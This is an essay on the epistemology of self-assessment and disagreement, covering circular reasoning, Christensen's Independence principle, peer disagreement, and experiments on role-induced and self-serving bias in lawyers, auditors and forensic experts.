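According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bergmann distinguishes harmless from harmful circular reasoning by whether the person already doubts the source of the belief. If a woman believes that her colour vision is faulty, or has considered the matter and can't decide, her beliefs about colours are no longer justified. She can't restore that justification by looking at tomatoes and noting that they look red and are red. But if she has never doubted her colour vision, her beliefs about colours are still justified, and she may be able to use them as evidence that it is reliable.

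This seems right about the woman with doubts, but it has odd results when people disagree about a source. Suppose two sisters grew up with the same guru. One has never questioned him, and the other has begun to doubt him. Each goes through a notebook of his sayings, accepts every one on his word, and concludes that he has a perfect record. By Bergmann's test, the sister with doubts has gained nothing, but the other may have learned that the guru is reliable, if he is. Since they read the same notebook and reasoned in the same way, it is hard to believe that one learned more because she had never questioned him.

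A better version of the test would ask whether there is good reason to doubt the source, whether or not anyone does. The trusting sister would then get no credit for failing to notice such reasons. If people as well informed and capable as she is reject the guru, their disagreement is some evidence against him, as Machuca argued about disagreement in general. On this version, circular support will often be harmful in exactly the serious disputes where people want a verdict. FIGG's engineers could reasonably rely on their calculations while nothing seemed wrong with the bridge. Once it had cracked, they had evidence against those calculations and could not answer that evidence by citing the calculations' results.

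Even the improved test does not explain what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning. She has no reason to doubt her gauge, and nobody disputes its accuracy, but she doesn't know whether it works, and a hundred mornings of bootstrapping do not seem to change that. Titelbaum's idea does explain her case. A source can therefore fail to support itself either because there is already reason to doubt it or because the test could not have counted against it.

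### Finding faults and ruling them out

A source of belief can fail some tests that rely on it. According to *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?*, it is dogmatic to think a witness reliable just because he says he is, but not necessarily a mistake to judge him by critically examining a large body of his testimony. Someone who makes forty statements about the same evening has many chances to contradict himself.

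Roxanne could use her gauge in the same way if her brother left the car alone. Suppose she parks, turns off the engine and reads the gauge ten times in a minute. If it reads full and then a quarter full, at least one reading is wrong. She can know this without trusting any of the readings, because she only has to suppose that they are all correct and see that they contradict each other. But to show from the readings that the gauge is accurate, she has to keep assuming that they are correct. It is therefore easier to find a fault in a source from its own output than to show that it has none.

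Ten matching readings would still let Roxanne be nearly certain that her gauge was not pointing at random. If it pointed at random to one of five marks, all ten readings would match only about once in two million tries. However, a gauge stuck at half would also give ten matching readings, as would one that always read a quarter of a tank too high. The difference between random and systematic error also matters for eyesight. Alvin Goldman suggested that the alternative to reliable vision we need to consider is vision that goes wrong at random. That would give us a mass of inconsistent beliefs, so we would not think our vision reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that our vision might instead go wrong systematically, and then we would go on trusting it.

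Alston thinks that human faculties have passed a test of this limited kind. Someone might have remembered discovering facts that implied memory is deceptive, or scientists studying perception might have found that people's beliefs about their surroundings have no regular connection with those surroundings. Neither has happened. Alston does not count this as proof that the faculties are reliable, since we used those same faculties to learn it, but it does remove one possible argument against them.

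A contradiction is also limited evidence, because it does not show which of two readings is wrong, and a source that contradicts itself once may still be right nearly all the time. Someone also has to notice the contradiction. Christensen's exhausted medical resident could work out the drug dose a second time. If he got a different answer, he would know he had made a mistake, but if he got the same answer, he might have been right both times or put the decimal point in the same wrong place twice.

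## Judging one's own reasoning without relying on it

Christensen's medical resident, awake for 27 hours, has read a chart and settled on a dose of 40 milligrams. Suppose he wonders whether tiredness has spoiled his thinking, and reassures himself that the chart supports 40 milligrams, so his thinking must be fine. He may be right about the chart. But he would have reassured himself in the same way if he had misread it and settled on some other dose, so his test, like Roxanne's test of her fuel gauge, could not have revealed the error.

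David Christensen, a philosopher at Brown University, asked in his 2018 lecture what the resident should do instead. The resident's 27 hours without sleep are *higher-order evidence*, which is evidence about how well someone is reasoning. The patient's weight and test results are *first-order evidence*, which bears on the dose itself. For the pilot at high altitude, the fuel gauge gives first-order evidence and the altimeter gives higher-order evidence. The two friends' disagreement about tomorrow's rain is higher-order evidence, since at least one of them has probably misread the data.

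Christensen thinks people should respond to such evidence by first estimating how reliable their thinking on the question is likely to be, and then using that estimate to adjust their confidence in the answer. *Independence*, a rule for making the estimate, requires people to judge their reliability without relying on the reasoning that the evidence has put in doubt. The resident may consider what he knows about sleep loss and how he has done on other long shifts, but not his calculation of the dose. Independence is milder than Sextus's complaint against philosophers who prefer their own judgement, because a party can follow the rule and still prefer its own answer if it has other grounds for doing so.

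### When an equal disagrees

Most of the debate about Independence concerns disagreement between *peers*, whom the philosopher Adam Elga defines as people equally likely to be right about the question. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen gives the example of two friends who often eat out together. They split the bill, add a 20 percent tip and round each share up to the next dollar. Each does the sum in her head. When they disagreed in the past, a calculator showed each to be right equally often. Tonight the bill is $71.20. One friend gets $43, which is correct, and the other gets $45.

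Christensen thinks that even the friend who is right should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43. With Independence, the argument goes like this:

1. The friends disagree, so at least one of them has made a mistake.
2. In judging who made it, neither may rely on her own sum.
3. Their past records are equally good, and neither is more tired or has drunk more wine.
4. So each should think the two answers about equally likely.

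People who think peers should often give up a lot of confidence in this way are called *conciliationists*, and those who think peers may often keep it are called *steadfast*. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly rejects the rule that a peer's opinion always deserves equal weight, but admits that some examples make the rule look almost trivially true. For example, if two people with equally good eyesight stand at a finish line and each sees a different horse win by a nose, it seems obvious that both should suspend judgement.

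Elga's argument for equal weight resembles the objection to Roxanne's bootstrapping. Justin (2025) illustrates the argument in *More Hope for Conciliationism* with two copy-editors who correct the same long series of articles without an answer key. Suppose that whenever they disagree about the number of mistakes, one of them is entitled to be 70 percent confident that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she should expect to have been right about 70 times and her colleague at most 30. She could then conclude that she is the better editor, although nobody has checked either editor's counts.

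Justin also explains why a real disagreement matters more than a possible one. Suppose the editors agree and are right about 80 percent of articles, agree and are wrong about 10 percent, and disagree about the other 10 percent, where each is right in half of those cases. Before they compare notes, each should be 85 percent confident of her count. Once they find that they disagree, each should drop to 50 percent. The mere possibility of disagreement gives them no reason to change their minds, because they could have disagreed about any article.

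Conciliation can require more confidence than either party had alone, rather than an average of the two. Christensen, in *Disagreement as Evidence*, describes a doctor who is 97 percent confident in a dose after allowing for her own fallibility. An equally qualified colleague, working separately, is 96 percent confident in the same dose. Averaging the two figures would slightly lower the first doctor's confidence, but it should rise, because her colleague might have disagreed and did not. If the doctors started from even odds and their errors were unrelated, it should rise to about 99.9 percent.

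### Relying on reasoning and citing facts about it

Independence seems to give the wrong answer when someone has been very careful. Christensen changes the restaurant example so that you work out your share on paper, check it, redo it by another method and then use a calculator several times, getting $43 every time. Your friend, who has also been writing and pressing keys, announces $45. Most people think you should hardly change your mind. But your only reason for suspecting your friend's answer seems to be that you have worked out the right one.

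Christensen replies that you have another reason to think your friend is wrong. Two clear-headed people who check a simple sum this thoroughly almost never get different answers, so something strange must have happened. One of you may be joking, lying, drunk or only pretending to check. You can rule out most of these possibilities more easily for yourself than for your friend, so your friend is more likely to be wrong. This argument uses facts about how you reached your answer but doesn't rely on the answer being correct, so you could have worked it out before the bill arrived.

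A useful test of whether someone is following Independence is whether her reason depends on the disputed sum. "I checked it by two methods" doesn't, because she could have estimated the reliability of that procedure in advance, but "It's $43, so she must be wrong" does. When both friends do the sum in their heads, an ordinary slip is by far the most likely explanation of their disagreement, and neither can rule out that she made it, because people often don't notice such slips.

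Facts about reasoning can also restore lost confidence. Christensen supposes that 99 percent of almanacs are right 98 percent of the time, while the remaining 1 percent, published by Acme, are right only 1 percent of the time. You know that yours is a good one. A stranger's almanac contradicts it on one point. If the question has only two possible answers and the almanacs' errors are unrelated, your confidence that yours is right should fall from 98 percent to about 60 percent. But if the stranger's almanac also contradicts yours on a second, unconnected point, your confidence about the first should rise back to about 93 percent. Two good almanacs seldom disagree twice in a row, so the stranger probably has an Acme.

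Someone who rejects everything you believe about a subject may give you less reason for doubt than someone who rejects one thing, but only if you have independent grounds for thinking that you are not the unreliable one. For example, if two people's almanacs disagree on everything, neither person can dismiss the other's almanac without having checked who published their own.

### A proof and a drug

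Kelly argues that Independence is unnecessary because people should already take all their evidence into account. When an expert rejects my view, her opinion becomes part of my evidence. If my evidence as a whole no longer supports the view, I can't use the view to dismiss her. Christensen agrees with the result but asks how an opinion could make any difference when the original evidence amounts to a proof. He answers with two maths tests.

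The first example is a multiple-choice test whose setters assigned the right answers at random to the letters A to E. Before a student reads question 8, she should give answer C, which is 15, a probability of 0.2 of being right. Then she reads the question, 2.5 × (9 − 3), and becomes almost certain that the answer is 15, so the statistic about letters no longer matters.

The other test has the same question but leaves a blank for the answer. The student writes 15 and is almost certain of it. She then learns that, before the test, someone gave her a drug that leaves people feeling clear-headed but makes them get such sums wrong four times in five. When she took it before, she got only 20 percent of her answers right. Christensen thinks her confidence in 15 should fall to about 0.2.

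In both tests the student has arithmetic that proves the answer is 15 and a statistic that, taken alone, would make 15 only 20 percent likely. She should remain confident in 15 when the statistic is about letters, but not when it is about the drug. Independence can explain this difference. Simply weighing the evidence can't, because no statistic can outweigh a proof. The drug gives her reason to doubt her arithmetic, so she must set the arithmetic aside when she estimates how likely she is to have done it correctly, which leaves her only the drug's record to use. Christensen therefore regards Independence as part of the correct way to take all one's evidence into account.

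The student's answer of 15 may be her best guess even if her confidence in it is only 0.2, because she has to spread the remaining 0.8 over all the other possible answers. But no one should rely on that guess for a drug dose.

The drug also matters only to the person who took it. As Christensen points out, a sober bystander who knows about the drug can do the sum herself and be confident of the result. Two people with the same facts can therefore justifiably have very different degrees of confidence. An outside judge can have this advantage, among others, over a party even if she is no cleverer and knows no more about the subject.

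*Conciliation without Command* (Chaturvedi and Kashyap, 2026) uses a similar comparison to examine why a peer's disagreement matters. The philosopher Fabienne Peter had argued that peers deliberating together are accountable to each other, so that a peer's claim is itself a reason to reconsider, rather like a command. Chaturvedi and Kashyap imagine a logician, Gargi, who is 90 percent confident that a conclusion follows from some premises. She should drop to 50 percent if an equally reliable logician is only 10 percent confident, or if she learns that she has taken a drug that makes her get half of such problems wrong. Accountability can't explain both changes, because nobody is accountable to a drug.

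They add that a peer's opinion still counts if she died without ever learning that you were working on the same problem. That seems right. If an engineering firm finds that a former employee's calculation contradicts its own, it has a reason for doubt even if nobody is there to argue for the other result. One difference between a peer's disagreement and a drug is that the disagreement favours a particular answer. If the options are 23, 25, 28 and 29, and you choose 28 while a peer chooses 25, you should become less confident in 28 and also think 25 more likely than 23 or 29.

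### The trick question

Michael Arsenault and Zachary Irving think people may sometimes rely on the disputed reasoning itself. In their example, you and a peer are taking a multiple-choice test that includes decoys, wrong answers that look right at first. You are about to choose C when you notice that it counts a 2 twice, so you choose A. Your peer chooses C. You can reasonably conclude that she fell for the decoy, and you would naturally explain this by pointing out that she counted the 2 twice. To make sure, you would recheck the mathematics rather than ask yourself whether C had really seemed to be a decoy.

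Christensen replies that you have a reason to trust your answer that doesn't rely on the mathematics. People who think they have spotted a decoy are usually right when they disagree with someone who chose it. Once you have that reason, you may use your answer to explain your peer's mistake. Going back over the mathematics helps because getting the same result twice is further evidence that you did it properly, even if you repeat the same steps.

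Christensen changes the test to find out which kind of reasoning justifies your confidence. It now has equal numbers of ordinary decoys and double decoys, which are right answers that look like decoys. In the past, when you thought you had spotted a decoy and your friend chose that answer, she was right as often as you were. You again notice that C seems to count a 2 twice. This time you shouldn't dismiss your friend's answer, although your mathematical argument against it is the same as before. If that argument had been enough on its own in the original test, it would be enough here too. The reply is convincing because only the evidence about how reliable you are has changed.

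### The better-informed believer

In another of Kelly's examples, a woman who knows the historical evidence for the Holocaust meets a denier who is ignorant of most of it. She should not lose confidence. Kelly thinks she may reason that her evidence strongly supports her belief, and that the denier's opinion is untrustworthy because he doesn't know that evidence. Independence seems to rule out this reasoning because it relies on her own assessment of the evidence.

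Christensen replies that the believer can cite facts about how she learned what she knows. She may have visited a museum, taken a course or read the work of historians, while the denier has consulted nothing comparable. Similarly, someone who remembers having eggs for breakfast can ignore the doubts of a friend who wasn't there. Kelly doesn't describe a case in which the believer lacks such facts, and it is hard to think of one.

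In *From Independence to Conciliationism: An Obituary*, Lord (2013) objects that finding some permitted reason for the right verdict isn't enough. Suppose you have moved into a flat where letters still arrive for Adams, a previous tenant. Priscilla, who sorts the post, therefore believes that Adams lives there. Lord accepts that Independence allows you to dismiss her opinion because you have more evidence, but he finds it bizarre that you may not then say what the evidence is.

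Christensen replies with the example of a forecaster, Wendy, who has the same data as you and an equally good record. You expect rain and she doesn't. It would be wrong to dismiss her opinion on the ground that the data support rain, even if they do. Lord needs to explain why you may argue this way against Priscilla but not against Wendy.

Lord thinks that whether you can dismiss someone's disagreement depends on how strong your original reasons are. In his example, your flatmate Mark has seen everything you have and is normally as good a judge as you, but he thinks that Adams still lives in the flat. Lord thinks your reasons are good enough to dismiss Mark's opinion, even if you find out that Mark is in his right mind.

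However, the restaurant example shows that the strength of the original reasons can't be the whole explanation. A sum done once in your head may have the same steps as one done on paper, and those steps prove equally well that the answer is $43. But you should hold firm only if you have checked the sum carefully, because a mistake is then much less likely. Lord's referee also seems less bizarre given that you may list your evidence after settling who is more reliable. Lord claims to have shown only that conciliationism can't be derived from a principle like Independence, not to have refuted it.

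Justin answers Lord differently, by narrowing Independence so that people need to set aside only the reasoning that the particular higher-order evidence puts in doubt. In his example, Rory has read a magazine article about the Black Death. Max, whom she considers her equal in common historical knowledge, says the Black Death never happened. Rory may not appeal to that common knowledge, but she may cite the article, because it goes beyond what she and Max both know. By the same reasoning, you could tell Priscilla who lives in your flat. But Justin admits that the problem remains if Max has read the article too, so his version doesn't help with Mark, who has all your evidence. A conciliationist still needs Christensen's argument for that case, which is that something strange must have happened, and probably not to you.

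### One calculation or any calculation

Han van Wietmarschen defends a weaker principle, which requires people to set aside only the reasoning that led them to their answer. If a peer disagrees with you on a maths test, this suggests that you made a slip on one question, not that you are bad at maths. So if you reasoned correctly, your evidence still justifies your answer. But your belief is no longer well founded, because you are basing it on reasoning that you now have cause to distrust. He concludes that you should suspend judgement anyway, so his principle gives people little support for keeping their controversial opinions.

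Christensen replies that the pilot has reason to distrust any calculation she makes from her instruments. She knows this before she looks at the fuel gauge, so there is no particular reasoning for her to set aside. Christensen contrasts her with a man who has strong evidence that a woman committed a crime, but believes it only because he dislikes her. He could go back to the evidence and believe it for good reasons. The pilot can't do this, because lack of oxygen would make her next calculation as doubtful as her last. Christensen therefore finds it odd to say that her evidence justifies believing she has enough fuel, when nobody with that evidence could rationally believe it.

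### What the principle still leaves open

Christensen thinks the greatest threat to Independence is that nobody has managed to state it precisely. He first proposes, roughly, that people should ignore the support first-order evidence gives to a claim if higher-order evidence suggests they are likely to misjudge that support, but he calls this formulation "not nearly good enough".

One difficulty is that the same fact can be evidence of both kinds. A colleague's forecast is evidence about the weather and about whether you have misread the data. It is also hard to decide how much to set aside. You can't dismiss your friend's $45 by saying that your shares came to $42.72 before rounding, even if she has never mentioned that figure. But if she agrees that they came to $42.72 and still insists on $45, it seems fair to use the steps that you both accept. Christensen once suggested setting aside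 only what is in dispute. In the 2018 lecture he leaned towards setting aside all the first-order support for the disputed claim, but he wasn't confident that this would work. Evidence that you are bad at judging your own reliability raises a further problem, because it puts your estimate of that reliability in doubt, and it is unclear what to do about it.

People who disagree about many things have few undisputed beliefs by which to judge each other. In Elga's example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about many related moral, religious and factual questions. Elga thinks that if Ann sets aside her views on all these questions, there is no longer any fact about how reliable she considers Beth. Christensen is less sure, because Ann may still know that Beth is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments. But he also imagines a man in a foil hat who says that most people are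 deluded and that only people in foil hats can think straight. If you set aside everything this man disputes, including your belief that you are sane, you have almost nothing left to judge him by.

Christensen considers two rules for such cases. Under the first, you must give way unless you have independent reason to think you are more reliable than the other person. Anyone could then force you to give up your beliefs by disputing enough of them. Christensen prefers the second, under which you should give way only to the extent that you have independent reason to think the other person is as reliable as you are. This lets you ignore the man in the foil hat. But a party could exploit this rule by disputing its critics' methods, competence and motives as well as their findings, which would leave fewer undisputed grounds for judging them. This would be harder if both sides had a record of past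 verdicts checked by someone else.

Conciliationists also have to decide how to respond to the many able philosophers who reject conciliationism. Dixon argued in 2024 that by their own rule they should suspend belief in it, and that any defence they offer will meet with disagreement too. Justin replies that conciliationists who average their peers' degrees of confidence could remain fairly confident if most peers leaned towards conciliationism and only a few strongly dissented. This shows that the view need not defeat itself, but not that philosophers' opinions are actually distributed that way. Christensen told the interview site 3:16 AM that he suspects he is "a bit more confident in Conciliationism than Conciliationism says I should be". He has also pointed out that other sensible rules can require people to doubt the rules themselves. Someone who has thought about a question for ten minutes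 should surely become less confident if many better-informed people unanimously disagree, but those people might also unanimously reject that rule.

### How a party can use it

Despite these problems, Independence lets a party judge itself partly from outside, by asking how often people in its position are right. The resident can ask how often doctors who have been awake for 27 hours choose the correct dose. Without using any figure from the calculations in doubt, FIGG's engineers could have asked how often designers are right when they tell a worried builder that large, growing cracks are harmless. They might not have found a good answer, because their bridge's design was so unusual, but the lack of one would have been a reason to be less confident.

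"I checked and I was right" does not answer a charge of bias, because "I was right" relies on the judgement being questioned. "I checked" is a fact about how the person reached that judgement, and its value as evidence depends on how often such a check would reveal the suspected fault. Repeating a calculation may reveal a slip, but a bias is likely to affect both attempts.

Christensen's man who undervalues women's CVs could reread a man's and a woman's CV and rank them the same way again. He would do better to have someone remove the names before he reads any. If he has already seen the names, he at least knows which way he is likely to be wrong and can raise the woman's rating a little. The tired resident can't correct his dose this way, because he doesn't know whether tiredness has made it too high or too low. He can only be less confident and ask a colleague who has slept.

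A critic who says that a party's stake has distorted its judgement also needs evidence. Almost everyone has some interest or attachment that might affect their judgement, and if pointing it out were enough to undermine that judgement, nobody could be confident of anything important to them. How much confidence a party should give up depends on how much stakes like its own actually distort judgements of that kind.

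## How a stake in the answer affects judgement

Real disputes make it hard to measure how much a stake distorts judgement, because people usually choose their sides. A lawyer who expects her client to win may have taken the case because it was strong. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning sides at random. If both groups then read the same documents, a consistent difference between their verdicts must come from the sides they were assigned.

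Even a trivial stake can change what people consider fair. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, describe a 1979 study in which people considered two workers, one who had earned $25 for seven hours and one who had worked ten. On average, they thought $30.29 was fair for the ten-hour worker if that was somebody else, but wanted $35.24 if it was themselves. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that negotiators' ideas of a fair deal also favoured their own side, even though failing to agree led to a strike that cost both sides money.

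### One accident and two sides

The best-known experiments use a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist is suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision with no witnesses. The driver had been drinking earlier that day, but may not have been impaired. The motorcyclist may have entered the junction carelessly, and his claim for pain and suffering looks inflated.

Two students, one playing the motorcyclist and the other the driver, get the same 27 pages of evidence and know that they are the same. The experimenters tell them that a judge has read those pages and set an award. The students then go through these steps:

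1. Each privately guesses the judge's award, and earns a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of it.
2. Each privately writes down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement.
3. They have 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes they make sealed offers. If the offers overlap, they settle at the midpoint, and if not, each loses $5,000 in legal fees.
4. If they never agree, the judge's award of $30,560 takes effect.

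In the versions played for cash, every $10,000 was worth a real dollar, and the driver started with ten dollars to pay from.

The first version, published in 1993, involved 80 undergraduates and 80 law students. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, report that the students playing the motorcyclist predicted an award $14,527 higher than those playing the driver did, a gap of almost half the award itself. The two sides' figures for a fair settlement differed by $17,709. Pairs whose figures were further apart took longer to settle and failed to settle more often.

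The students were probably not just bluffing. Their opponents never saw the guesses, so nobody could gain by exaggerating, and an honest guess might earn a dollar. But the link between biased guesses and failed settlements was only a correlation. Stubborn people may both overrate their case and refuse reasonable offers, so the overrating might not cause the refusals.

### Learning one's side before or after reading

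Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested how a stake affects judgement by varying when people learned their roles in a dispute between a motorcyclist and a driver. Half the pairs knew their roles from the start. The other half learned them just before negotiating, after they had read the file, guessed the award and written down a fair settlement. About 28 percent of the first group failed to settle, compared with about 6 percent of the second.

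The people in the second group could hardly have slanted their guesses, since they did not yet know their roles. Similar guesses from them would therefore prove little. Their settlement rate is much more informative. When they negotiated, they had the same opponents, fees and money at stake as everyone else, yet they settled more often. If people failed to agree only because each wanted more money, learning their roles half an hour later should have made no difference.

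After the negotiation, when both groups knew their roles, everyone rated how much weight a judge would give to 16 arguments, eight for each side. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) reports that the bias was still larger among those who had known their roles while reading. This suggests that a stake biases people largely while they are taking in the evidence and deciding what matters. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the hypothesis behind the experiment, which was that people find it easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. The second group may also have felt bound by the figures they had written down, in which case writing down an early estimate would itself help limit bias.

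The direction of the 1995 result looks more trustworthy than its size, which may have been overstated. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles first. However, the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the original and new results favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still counted the replication as a success, which seems generous. Their results did support the proposed mechanism, though, because differences in how people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's role.

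### Kunda's account of motivated reasoning

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished two kinds of goal to explain how honest people reach convenient conclusions. Someone with an *accuracy goal* wants the right answer, whatever it is, and tends to think harder and use the methods they consider best. Someone with a *directional goal* wants a particular answer, so they search their memory for facts and rules that support it and are more critical of evidence against it.

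Kunda thought that people with directional goals still want to seem reasonable to themselves. They can believe what they want only if they can make a case for it that might persuade a neutral person, so evidence limits what they can believe. A student playing the motorcyclist can convince herself that the driver was drunk, because he had been drinking, but not that he confessed.

In an experiment Kunda published in 1987, people read an article saying that caffeine put women at risk of a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, who had nothing to fear from the disease, heavy and light coffee drinkers found it about equally convincing. The difference among women disappeared when the article described the disease as mild. Kunda concluded, in a passage quoted by Landeo, that self-serving biases "do not occur in the absence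 of motivational pressures".

### A bias that outlasts its motive

If people are biased only because they want a certain answer, the bias should fade once they stop wanting it. *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2012) tested this with 149 students in Bonn. Each played an intern for the prosecution or the defence in the trial of a man accused of stealing money from his employer's safe. They read the evidence and spent 20 minutes sketching a speech for their side. After their work as advocates was over, they guessed how a real German court had decided the case, with €5 for a correct answer.

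Sixty-four percent of the prosecution interns predicted a conviction, compared with 50 percent of the defence interns. In a second experiment, with 92 students, Engel and Glöckner offered €100 for a correct answer and paid it to one person in ten. The students took almost twice as long to decide, but the gap between the two sides was 16 points, about the same as before. In this smaller sample, the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

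Engel and Glöckner also measured how the students' view of the evidence changed. Before mentioning the trial, they asked the students to rate similar facts in harmless settings on a 1,000-point scale. One question was how likely a bystander is to be right if he is 95 percent sure that he saw a certain person bring flowers for a colleague. After the trial, the students rated the evidence again. In the first experiment, both sides marked down the evidence against them more than they marked up the evidence in their favour. The prosecution interns marked down the evidence of innocence by 125 points and marked up the evidence of guilt by only about 10. The defence interns marked down the evidence of guilt by about 55 points and hardly changed their view of the rest.

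Engel and Glöckner think this happens because people make sense of complicated evidence by forming a coherent story, then give less weight to whatever doesn't fit it, including new facts. On this view, an advocate's role determines which story they form first, and they then keep believing it even without any further wish to. This does not refute Kunda, since the students may have wanted their side to win while they were writing their speeches. But it shows that a reason to be accurate may come too late if people have already read the evidence as partisans.

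The students who took longest to answer showed no significant bias in either experiment. Engel and Glöckner do not claim that slowing down removes bias, because people who were already less biased may have found the question harder and so taken longer.

The real court would have convicted the man by three judges to one. The prosecution interns were therefore right more often than the defence interns, but only because their bias happened to favour the court's verdict.

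Being assigned a side can bias even law students, who are taught to argue either side. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested 391 students at two leading American law schools. In groups of three, they held a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading, with one arguing for the government, one for the defendant and one acting as the judge. Afterwards they predicted anonymously who would win. Half of the government's advocates predicted a government win, compared with 40 percent of the judges and a fifth of the defendant's advocates. The gap between the two sides' advocates was about as large whether students received their roles half an hour or five days before the argument.

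These students had no client and no money at stake, and their only connection to their side was that it had been assigned to them. An assigned position can evidently distort judgement even without much of a stake in the outcome. Spamann also points out that a 30-point gap is consistent with 70 percent of the students being unbiased. The average does not show whether most students were slightly biased or a few were strongly biased.

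### Auditors and expert witnesses

Professional reputation and training might protect people who judge for a living. Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman examined the position of auditors in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010). In their experiments, people read the same information about a company and estimated its value, some on behalf of a seller and others on behalf of a buyer. Their public estimates favoured the side they worked for. Their private estimates did too, even when the experimenters paid them for accuracy, so they seem to have believed what they reported rather than just being tactful.

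*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Bazerman, Moore and George Loewenstein, describes a study of 139 working auditors. The auditors read about several doubtful pieces of bookkeeping. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30 percent more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules. They had no real client to lose by being strict. Real auditors do, but they also have a reputation to protect, so the experiment can't show how large the bias is in practice.

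In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same sex offenders from their files. They led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Each expert scored the offenders on two standard measures of risk. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average score on the prosecution side above about 80 percent of the scores on the defence side.

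The bias was larger on the measure that required more judgement from the expert. This was a checklist for psychopathy, on which the scorer must decide such things as how much remorse a man feels. The other measure is scored mostly from facts in the record, such as his age and previous convictions. The experts were equally qualified and equally partisan on both measures, so the difference in bias probably came from how much judgement each required.

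### When different beliefs look like bias

People with different beliefs can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose a designer is 99 percent sure that a bridge is sound because she has checked it thoroughly, and an inspector who knows less is 80 percent sure. They find a crack of a kind that is four times as likely in an unsound bridge as in a sound one. The designer should still be about 96 percent sure, while the inspector should drop to 50 percent. She will look to the inspector like someone defending her own work, even though both have given the crack the same weight.

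In *Thinking Clearly about Causal Inferences of Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2020), Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that the results of many experiments on political bias can be explained in two ways. People in these experiments rate evidence more highly when it suits their party than when it offends it, and researchers often conclude that they are protecting their political identity. But Democrats and Republicans also start with different beliefs about the facts, and it is reasonable to be more suspicious of a study whose result seems unlikely. Randomly assigning which study people see doesn't separate the two explanations, because researchers can't randomly assign people's politics.

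The same objection applies to Kunda's study of coffee drinkers. A woman who has drunk coffee for years without harm has some reason to doubt that it is dangerous. Men who drank a lot of coffee had similar experience of it but no special doubts about the article. This only partly answers the objection, because a man's good health is weaker evidence about a risk to women.

The objection is much weaker against the experiments on lawsuits. The students had no opinion about the motorcycle accident before they read about it, and the experimenters assigned their roles at random. As Spamann explains, if two such groups consistently give different probabilities to the same event, at least one of them must be wrong. The difference doesn't show which side is biased, or whether both are. The objection regains its force outside the laboratory. Research on practising lawyers shows that they are too optimistic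 about their own cases, but they had some choice about which cases to take. Similarly, people who believe in their firm's product may have joined the firm because of that belief, rather than acquiring it there.

Even reasonable expectations can distort judgement by changing the evidence. Autor describes an experiment by Saul Kassin, Christine Goldstein and Kenneth Savitsky (2003) in which volunteers interrogated suspects, some of whom had committed a mock theft of $100 while others had done nothing. Interrogators who had heard that 80 percent of suspects were guilty were more likely to think their suspect guilty than those who had heard 20 percent. That difference alone could be reasonable. But people who only listened to recordings judged 40 percent of suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt, compared with 30 percent when the interrogator had expected innocence. They also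 thought suspects sounded more defensive when the interrogator had expected guilt. The gap between 40 and 30 percent was not quite statistically significant, but it suggests that an outsider can inherit a party's bias by relying on evidence the party has collected.

### Why looking inward does not find bias

In earlier research on the motorcycle case, the experimenters told some people about the bias before they negotiated. Babcock and colleagues report that this changed neither the size of the bias nor the number of settlements. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

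Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described a series of common biases to people, who generally said they were less prone to them than others were. The researchers named this tendency the *bias blind spot* in a 2002 paper of that title. In another study, people rated themselves on various good qualities, and many put themselves above average. The researchers then explained that most people overrate themselves in this way. Most of those who had rated themselves above average still said their ratings were accurate, or even too modest.

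Pronin thinks the blind spot comes from using different evidence for ourselves and for other people. We judge other people's bias by their actions, such as the auditor siding with her client. To judge our own bias, we examine our thoughts and intentions. We find a sincere effort to be fair and reasons for our decision, and conclude that we were fair.

Searching one's mind for bias is a bad test in the same way as Roxanne's check of her fuel gauge, because a fair person and a biased one will usually get the same reassuring result. When a prosecution intern decided that an alibi was weak, he would have been aware of thinking about the alibi but probably not of how his role had affected the weight he gave it. To notice the effect, he would have to know how he would have rated the alibi if he had been working for the defence, and he can't discover that by introspection.

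In *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* (2007), Pronin and Matthew Kugler had some people read about how much mental activity happens outside awareness. Afterwards, these people no longer claimed to be less biased than others, though admitting to as much bias as everyone else does not by itself make a person less biased.

Telling people to be neutral has a similar weakness. In two semesters, Spamann reminded half of the students that they were no longer advocates and should answer as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 points among students who saw the reminder and 31 points among all those in the study who received their roles in class but saw no reminder, a difference that chance could easily explain. The reminder did make students more likely to predict a government win. In those two semesters, 42 percent of those who saw it did so, compared with 24 percent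 of those who did not. The students who saw it may have taken neutrality to mean moving towards even odds, which is different from correcting for the influence of their assigned side.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

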